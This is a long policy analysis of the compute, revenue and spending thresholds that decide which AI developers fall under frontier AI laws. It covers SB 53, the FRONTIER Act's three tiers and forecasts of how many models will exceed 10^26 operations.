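The sample definition includes "any activity intended to develop or train" broadly capable models, but it doesn't specify how to count equipment that lasts several years. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips, uses them only for research over five years, and spends another $300 million a year on salaries and data. If the whole purchase counts when the developer pays for it, the first year's total is $3.3 billion. If the cost is spread evenly over the chips' working life, as is normal in company accounts, the total is $900 million each year and the developer never crosses the threshold.

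Shared resources cause a similar problem. The same chips may train a new model at night and serve customers during the day, and an engineer may work on both research and a product. A cloud company may also invest in a laboratory by giving it computing time instead of cash. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests using reasonable estimates based on market value where precise figures aren't available, as accountants already do for some assets.

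For an individual model, Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on the project except labour and hardware purchases. This includes the cost of failed versions and of any larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure greatly understated the cost of the whole project because it excluded the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1.

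A company-wide total avoids this problem when one company builds both models, because its research budget includes both costs. It also removes the need to decide which model a piece of basic research belongs to, a question to which Casper and colleagues found no clean answer. However, the total for a given year depends on how spending is split between years. A project that costs $800 million in each of two years costs $1.6 billion overall but does not exceed $1 billion in either year.

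Lawmakers must also decide whether spending on safety work counts. If it does, a developer that spends $950 million on making models more capable and $80 million on making them safer has a total of $1.03 billion, and its safety work would bring it under the law. Casper and colleagues would exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, but they would require a detailed justification that an auditor can check, since companies could otherwise relabel ordinary research as safety research.

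Even a precise definition is of limited use if outsiders can't see a company's figures. Many AI developers are private companies that don't publish accounts, and a listed company's total for research and development doesn't show how much was spent on broadly capable AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier New York policy on AI, that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

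Compute thresholds have the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American, European and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Spending at least leaves invoices, payrolls and bank records, so an auditor with access to them could reconstruct much of the total. A legislature could require itemised accounts starting some way below the threshold, which would make it harder for a developer that spent $1.1 billion to report only $950 million.

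Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute triggers, either of which would be enough. A developer can cut costs by using machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute, or cut compute by paying people to write data, which is expensive. Lowering one measure in these ways tends to raise the other, so having both triggers makes them harder to avoid.

### Costs spread among several companies

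A developer with a $1.6 billion research budget might try to evade a spending test by splitting the budget between two companies, with $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking rules take common control into account. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt at evasion to be obvious, since only a few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

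The banking approach is the most useful for a threshold because legislators can write it into the definition. A developer then knows in advance that it must add the two budgets together, whereas the other methods often depend on how a court views the facts after a dispute has begun. SB 53 already combines revenue in this way through its rule on affiliates. The sample wording for the spending test refers only to "an individual or entity", so a legislature that adopted it would need to add a similar rule.

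A common-control rule doesn't combine the spending of independent companies that work together. If two laboratories with different owners each spend $700 million on a shared model, neither passes $1 billion. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which brings the total to $1.4 billion. That rule still wouldn't cover companies without a formal agreement. One company could publish a partly trained model, another could download and finish it, and the law would count their spending separately.

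## The FRONTIER Act in Congress: compute, revenue and spending together

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test and a spending test. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and receive the developers' reports.

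### Three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Two higher tiers depend on what the developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
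| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill requires a developer to meet every test in a given row of the table. The thresholds for a large developer, the middle tier, average about $17 million a year in revenue and about $333 million a year in AI spending. SB 53's revenue threshold, $500 million in a single year, is 30 times as high. Almost any company that sells AI and can afford a frontier model will pass the bill's revenue test for large developers, so spending usually determines whether it counts as one.

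Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's tier can change on the first day of any month, which removes most of the delay in SB 53. The fast-growing company in the earlier example, which starts with $10 million in monthly sales in January 2027, wouldn't become large under SB 53 until January 2029. Its total sales would pass $50 million by the end of April 2027. If the FRONTIER Act were in force and the company had also spent $1 billion, it would become large on 1 May 2027, 20 months sooner.

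The bill counts spending on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which includes safety work. It also counts spending on AI models that aren't broadly capable, so if a carmaker trains one frontier model, its spending on self-driving software counts.

The bill also counts the full cost of equipment at purchase, even if the company's accounts spread that cost over several years. If the developer in the earlier example buys its $3 billion of chips in January 2027, it passes the $1 billion spending threshold at once. In February 2030 the purchase drops out of the 36-month window, leaving only the developer's other spending of $300 million a year, or $900 million in total. The developer then leaves the large tier, even if it uses the chips for two more years.

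The definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting error. It covers companies that control one another, or share a controlling owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out the simplest case, a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court might read the clause more broadly, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

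### What each tier must do

Each tier has its own duties and all those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Duties it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. |
| Large frontier developer | Write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Hire an independent auditor every year. Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months. Register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee. |
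| Very large frontier developer | Hire a licensed private verifier to assess continuously whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. |

The lowest tier is stricter than California's. A developer must report the theft of a model or loss of control over it even if nobody has been hurt, and any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The release report must also cover risk assessments, but only those the developer carried out under its safety framework. Since developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, a small developer could leave that part nearly empty.

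The bill's strongest power also applies to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. An order also covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. However, it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, so it does not stop an unrelated company that distils the model.

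The two upper tiers differ in what an outsider must assess. An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, while a verifier judges whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

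This duty begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. Licensing one could take some time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, argues that no healthy market for verifiers exists and that government examiners must therefore do the work at first. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the top tier would have the same duties as the middle one.

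### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule comes out.

Only Congress could set a threshold below the bill's original figures. The bill is less clear on whether the Under Secretary could reverse an earlier increase. It lets the Under Secretary increase the amounts "specified" in the Act, so a rule that lowered the compute threshold from 4 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations would arguably still be an increase over the specified 10^26. But the required review considers only increases, which suggests that the drafters weren't considering reductions.

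The restriction fits poorly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of more efficient hardware and better training methods. The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold when cheaper hardware brings more developers above it, but cannot lower it when better methods let developers build dangerous models below it.

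Suppose that training a model capable of causing a catastrophe takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2027, and that better methods halve this number every year. In 2029, training such a model takes exactly 10^26 operations, which is no longer above the threshold, so its developer has no duties. If the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26 in 2028 to spare smaller firms, developers of these models stop having duties a year earlier.

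The covered group could still grow, because AI budgets are rising and inflation makes the dollar thresholds easier to reach. The Under Secretary could offset that growth, but could not cover a developer again if it had fallen below the original thresholds by becoming more efficient. Over time, the power would tend to keep the group small and limited to the biggest spenders, even if other developers also had dangerous models.

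The effect of raising a threshold also depends on which one is raised. A higher spending threshold moves some developers down a tier, where they still report incidents, while a higher compute threshold removes developers from all three tiers and exempts their models from emergency orders.

States could not easily fill these gaps, because the bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. This clause defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. If the Under Secretary removed a company from the covered group, California could not require it to publish a safety framework for catastrophic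 risks.

### What changed after June

Seven weeks before introducing the bill, Obernolte and Trahan released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its definitions used compute and revenue but not spending.

| | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | More than 10^26 operations |
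| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

The June draft did not cover a start-up with no revenue, however large its model, but the July bill gives it the basic duties. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending drops from the June draft's upper tier to the July bill's lowest.

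The sponsors also changed the role of licensed verifiers. In the June draft, a single review covered both a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework. The July bill separates the two and reserves the adequacy review for very large developers. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The override in the July bill has no end date but is limited to the three subjects.

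Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended the spending test in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He said that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development would confine the bill to a handful of companies and let smaller innovators avoid red tape. His description fits the upper tiers well, but the lowest tier has no spending test and covers a start-up as soon as it begins training a large enough model.

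### Three invented developers

The table applies the bill, the June draft and SB 53 to three developers whose finances stay the same for three years. The first is an electronics manufacturer that trains its own model. The second is a research laboratory with wealthy investors and no products. The third has found a way to train a model that performs as well as models trained with five times as much compute.

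| | Manufacturer | Research laboratory | Low-cost developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model, in operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | None | $100 million |
| Yearly AI development spending | $300 million | $4 billion | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| June draft | Large frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |
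| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |

The manufacturer's AI spending over 36 months is $900 million, just short of the $1 billion threshold, so its $60 billion in revenue makes no difference. SB 53 requires it to have a safety framework because of what it earns from selling electronics. Basing the duty on unrelated revenue is the main oddity of the California law, and the spending test corrects it.

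The laboratory spends $12 billion over 36 months, enough for the top tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. Sales of $17 million a year would make it large. It would need more than $5 billion in revenue over three years to become very large. Until then, no verifier would have to assess its safeguards, although it spends 13 times as much on AI as the manufacturer.

Even the laboratory's place in the lowest tier is open to dispute, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". A laboratory with these costs might hold $4 billion of investors' money in the bank, which would earn $160 million a year at 4% interest. If interest counts as revenue, the laboratory becomes large within months. Company accounts usually show interest separately from sales, so the laboratory would have a reasonable argument that interest doesn't count.

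Replacing "and" with "or" would put the laboratory in the top tier, but it would put the manufacturer there too, because of its electronics sales. Deleting the revenue test would work better, since it would move only the laboratory to the top tier. Franklin's argument for the bill concerns only the spending test. The revenue test may be meant to protect laboratories that haven't started selling anything, but a laboratory that has spent $1 billion on AI hardly needs that protection.

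The low-cost developer falls below the compute threshold, so changing the dollar figures for revenue and spending would not bring it under the Act. The Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold.

### Other federal proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a blueprint for federal legislation in 2026. OpenAI's, released on 2 June, proposes that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't define the threshold for this category, and argues that its promise to protect start-ups depends entirely on where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance. If Congress copied the definition all three states use, the threshold would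 be $500 million in yearly revenue.

Anthropic's June framework does give figures. It would cover the laboratory in the table, because spending more than $1 billion a year on research is enough to qualify, even with no revenue. It would exclude the manufacturer unless the manufacturer's AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year. It would also exclude the low-cost developer, which passes the compute threshold of 10^25 operations but falls short on both revenue and research spending.

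ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. At the October 2026 transaction price, a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $190 million, so most developers that have recently trained a frontier model would automatically meet the spending test. The test mainly exempts developers that have stopped training large models. ARI would cover the laboratory, and would also cover the manufacturer in a year when it trained a model of this size.

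Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to ability. The regulator could lower the threshold as well as raise it, while the FRONTIER Act allows only increases. Eventually, the regulator would replace compute with a definition based on what models can do, the only one of these approaches that could cover the low-cost developer.

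### The bill's prospects

The Speaker referred the FRONTIER Act to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill approved by House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

The sponsors are now rewriting it. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would make federal law a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not come out when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported this ten days later. If the change stays in the bill, SB 53 could still require the manufacturer to have a safety framework. But someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's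 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For instance, a state law with a lower revenue threshold but weaker audits would protect the public better in one respect and worse in another.

Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan will be in the House majority and Obernolte in the minority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

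## Whether money tests keep the covered group steady as compute gets cheaper

Legislators added money tests partly to stop a fixed compute threshold from covering ever smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. But training runs also grow because developers spend more on them each year, and a cost threshold does not offset that.

### Price and spending

The two causes multiply:

- growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

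A developer therefore approaches a fixed compute threshold at the combined rate, a cost threshold at the rate its spending grows, and a revenue threshold at the rate its sales grow. In each case, the time it takes is:

- years to reach the threshold = log(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on its largest training run, and a legislature sets a compute threshold at the number of operations that $100 million buys today. The developer is then a factor of ten below both that threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. If its spending grows 2.5-fold a year and the number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, the compute used in its largest run grows 3.5-fold a year. It crosses the compute threshold in 1.8 years and the cost threshold in 2.5. If its spending stays flat, it still crosses the compute threshold in 6.8 years because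 compute gets cheaper, but it never crosses the cost threshold.

Those growth rates are only illustrative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly.

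Other estimates of spending growth are lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's model database to show that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about 2.0 times a year. The database may be missing some of the most expensive recent runs because developers now disclose less about their training.

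The table repeats the example with these rates. Every row assumes that operations per dollar grow 1.49 times a year.

| Developer's spending | Yearly growth factor | Years to the compute threshold | Years to the cost threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows Epoch AI's frontier trend | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Follows the trend from 2016 to 2024 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Follows the costliest run since GPT-4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
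| Grows by 20% a year (assumed) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| Stays flat (assumed) | 1.0 | 5.8 | Never |

The cost threshold delays coverage by five to fifteen months for a developer whose budget grows as fast as the leaders', and by years for one whose budget grows slowly. It therefore works well for keeping out a university or a small firm with a steady budget, but does little to keep out a start-up that raises several times as much money each year as the year before.

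A cost threshold can offset only the part of the growth in training compute that comes from cheaper computing. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, that part is 24% at Epoch AI's rates and 37% at the rate from Poleg's chart. Higher spending accounts for the rest. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would make little difference. If consumer prices rose by 3% a year, the developer in the table's first row would cross an adjusted cost threshold about 16 days later than a fixed one. To keep pace with the leaders' budgets, a threshold of $100 million in 2024 would have had to rise to about $1.2 billion in 2026.

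Prices don't fall smoothly either. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rental prices can also rise. The price of renting an H100 rose 35% between January and September 2026, so a developer that repeated an $80 million run on rented H100s would have paid $108 million the second time, crossing a $100 million threshold without training a larger model.

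A threshold on the full cost of development would keep the covered group steadier than one on compute cost alone, because compute gets cheaper faster than the other expenses. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, each costing tens of millions of dollars. Suppose a model takes $60 million of compute and $40 million of staff time. A year later the same compute costs about $40 million, a third less, but the whole project costs about $80 million, only a fifth less. The cost tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only compute.

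### Revenue can grow faster than training costs

A revenue threshold doesn't depend on the price of compute, but the group it covers can still change quickly as developers' sales grow. Epoch AI calculates that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's grew 10-fold, slowing to 7-fold after July 2025. A developer with $50 million in yearly sales would reach $500 million in 1.9 years at OpenAI's rate and in one year at Anthropic's initial rate. Few laboratories will grow as fast as these two, and at 20% a year the same increase would take 12.6 years.

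A company can cross SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold abruptly. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, so Anthropic first met the test in January 2026, the month the law took effect. If the law had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic would have been below the threshold all year. Yet its revenue was already running at $4 billion a year that July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

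Anthropic published these accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. The 2024 figure, which would have determined its tier in 2025, therefore appeared in a public filing almost 22 months after 2024 ended.

A spending test would have covered Anthropic sooner. It spent about $3.4 billion in 2024, the sum of its revenue and its $2.98 billion operating loss. Even if much of this went to serving customers, its research spending probably exceeded the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. But the group covered by a spending threshold also changes over time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At the faster rate, a laboratory's spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion in 20 months.

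The FRONTIER Act's longer, 36-month window smooths this growth only a little. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 totaled $5.012 billion, so in January 2026 the company would have passed the bill's $5 billion revenue test for the top tier by $12 million. It earned another $16.3 billion in the next six months, and by July its 36-month total was more than four times the threshold.

### A forecast of how many models exceed 10^26

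The most detailed forecasts of what happens to a fixed compute threshold count models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, simulated releases up to the end of 2028 in four steps:

1. They projected all the computing that AI will use, with median growth of 4.1 times a year. This gives a published forecast of 3.4 times three times as much weight as the historical rate of 6.3.
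2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments, running finished models and other uses take the rest.
3. They assumed that each year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training total, and divided that total among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%.
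4. They drew models at random in each size range until the models used up its share, then counted those above each threshold.

The table gives the medians from 1,000 simulations, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two counts are cumulative, while the last covers only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
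| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more new models every year, although the percentage growth slows. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. They had already used data from those years to set the method's assumptions, so the result is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest in calling it considerable.

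The forecast doesn't test any money threshold, but a rough calculation shows how SB 1047's $100 million test would have changed its model count. At the October 2026 transaction price, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million. If operations per dollar then grow by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost drops to $100 million around mid-2028. By the end of that year, $100 million buys about 1.25 × 10^26 operations. Interpolating between the forecast's medians for 10^26 and 10^27 suggests that about 73 of the 81 models would be above this level. The cost test would have excluded at most eight, and probably fewer, since most of the 81 would have started training when prices were higher.

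The forecast also counts models, whereas the state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover developers. Twenty models might come from twenty companies or from four. The forecast limits the number of developers only through the assumed size of the largest run. If that run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale; if it takes 5%, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to join the frontier, so they gave the smaller shares more weight than they had for earlier years.

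### Counts and projections from Epoch AI

A month after that forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached somewhat higher numbers by a different method. It started with investment in the largest run, then projected chip performance, the length of training and how other models compare in size. In its median scenario, about 30 models exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians are 24 for the end of 2026 and 47 for the end of 2027.

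Part of the difference between the two forecasts could come from definitions. Epoch AI counts only models with a distinct training run, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. But Epoch AI's own scenarios differ by more than the two forecasts do, from 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one.

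By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The count of 33 is within the range Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2025, and the count of two is one below their range for models above 10^26. However, the list stops about halfway through 2025, so it can't show whether their forecast for 10^26 was too high.

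Model counts exaggerate the number of developers. The 33 models on the list come from 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio, Kumar and Manning's 81 models would come from about 29 developers. Even that may be too many, because the leaders can release several large models a year while most newcomers release only one.

### Which developers met each test

Applying the tests to individual companies mostly requires estimates. The table covers the five laboratories that Epoch AI places at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It uses the current definitions for all three years, although SB 53 took effect only in 2026.

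| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | xAI, from about November (inferred) | xAI (estimate); Anthropic (speculative estimate) | xAI (estimate); Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (inferred) |
| Compute for one run cost more than $100 million | xAI, from about November (inferred) | xAI, about $580 million (estimate); Anthropic, about $190 million (speculative estimate) | All five (inferred, except xAI) |
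| Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | Google and Meta (reported); OpenAI (estimate); xAI (inferred) | Google and Meta (reported); OpenAI (estimate); xAI (inferred) | Google, Meta and Anthropic (reported); OpenAI (estimate); xAI (inferred) |
| Compute and revenue tests together, as in SB 53's upper tier | xAI, from about November (inferred) | xAI (inferred) | All five (inferred) |

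The cost estimates assume $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI uses the same formula and the same H100 peak speed to convert operations into dollars. The 2024 entries for xAI are based on Grok-3's release in February 2025. Epoch AI's researchers usually assume that frontier runs of that period took about 100 days, so training had probably begun by early November 2024. Other models released in 2026 may have been in training in 2025. If so, the 2025 entries are incomplete.

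Surprisingly, OpenAI, the company with the best-known chatbot, might have released no model trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of summer 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $81 million, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is uncertain, however. Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, and when it tested that method on models whose training compute was known, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

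OpenAI passes the revenue test in all three years, based on revenue estimated backwards from its later sales. Its annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, according to You and Bye. If that figure had grown 3.4 times a year, it would have reached $1 billion in mid-2023, and OpenAI would have earned about $650 million in the second half of that year alone. Whether xAI passes depends on how the test treats affiliates. Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite businesses earn far more than $500 million a year.

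The 2026 entries for compute are inferred from the companies' resources. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of the year. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost about 3% of that. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak, the whole site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days.

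In 2025 the compute and revenue tests picked out different companies. OpenAI met the revenue test but may not have had a model that met the compute test. Anthropic may have had such a model, but its revenue the year before was too low. By 2026 all five companies met the revenue test, so it can reduce the covered group only by moving smaller developers to the lower tier.

The differences also show how much a year-by-year count depends on chance. SB 53's upper tier would have grown from one of these five companies to all five within a year, and cheaper compute explains little of that growth. Anthropic's sales rose almost twelvefold, and companies that had mostly stayed below 10^26 operations had enough computing power to far exceed it.

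### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold rises with the compute of the largest model, so a legislature does not have to keep raising a fixed number. Kumar and Manning give the example of a regulator that resets the threshold every three months. Its rules would cover any new model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the start of that period.

Such a threshold also needs no separate adjustment for prices. If everyone pays the same market price for compute, a model that uses a tenth of the largest model's compute costs a tenth as much to train. A general fall in prices lowers both costs by the same proportion, and if training budgets grow generally, the threshold rises with them.

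The forecast's median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year above this threshold, largely because of its assumptions. The number of models near the frontier depends on how much compute they share and how large each one is. In the simulation, they always share about 90% of total training compute, and their sizes are proportional to the largest run, which is also a share of that total. The total therefore cancels out. The midpoint for the largest run is about 16% of the total. If the sizes of the models near it are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average is 39% of the largest run. The expected number of models is then 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39), or about 14, however fast training compute grows.

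Actual counts were less steady. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 7 models came within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 or 56 new models near the largest run, depending on how many developers can afford to keep up.

The size of the covered group depends partly on the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half the rate of frontier training compute, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, the largest runs will take a rising share of the world's computing power and fewer developers will come close to them. But Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top laboratories may hold so much of the world's compute that their share can't keep rising, and their compute can grow only as fast as total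 production. Other developers could then catch up, and a relative threshold would cover more of them.

One very large training run can also change the group immediately. Before Grok-3, the largest model in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with 5 × 10^25 operations, so a relative threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model the size of GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have been well above the threshold before Grok-3 and below it afterwards, though it would have been no less dangerous. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and many developers don't disclose this. The regulator would have to collect those figures and publish at least the resulting threshold.

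The same problem grows over time. The median forecast includes three models above 10^28 operations by the end of 2028. A relative threshold would then be at least 10^27, so a new model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would be exempt despite using nine times SB 53's current threshold. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risks come from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. If the ability to help someone make a biological weapon appears at a certain level of compute, a model with that ability still has it after another company trains a larger one.

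### A year behind the best

A relative threshold can be based on a model's performance instead of the compute behind it. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Because the definition includes systems, a model combined with the software built around it can qualify even if the model alone does not. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers only models, and only those that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

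Neither definition mentions cost or compute, so a distilled model that performs about as well as the leading models counts even if its developer spent very little, and a huge but badly trained model is excluded if it scores too low.

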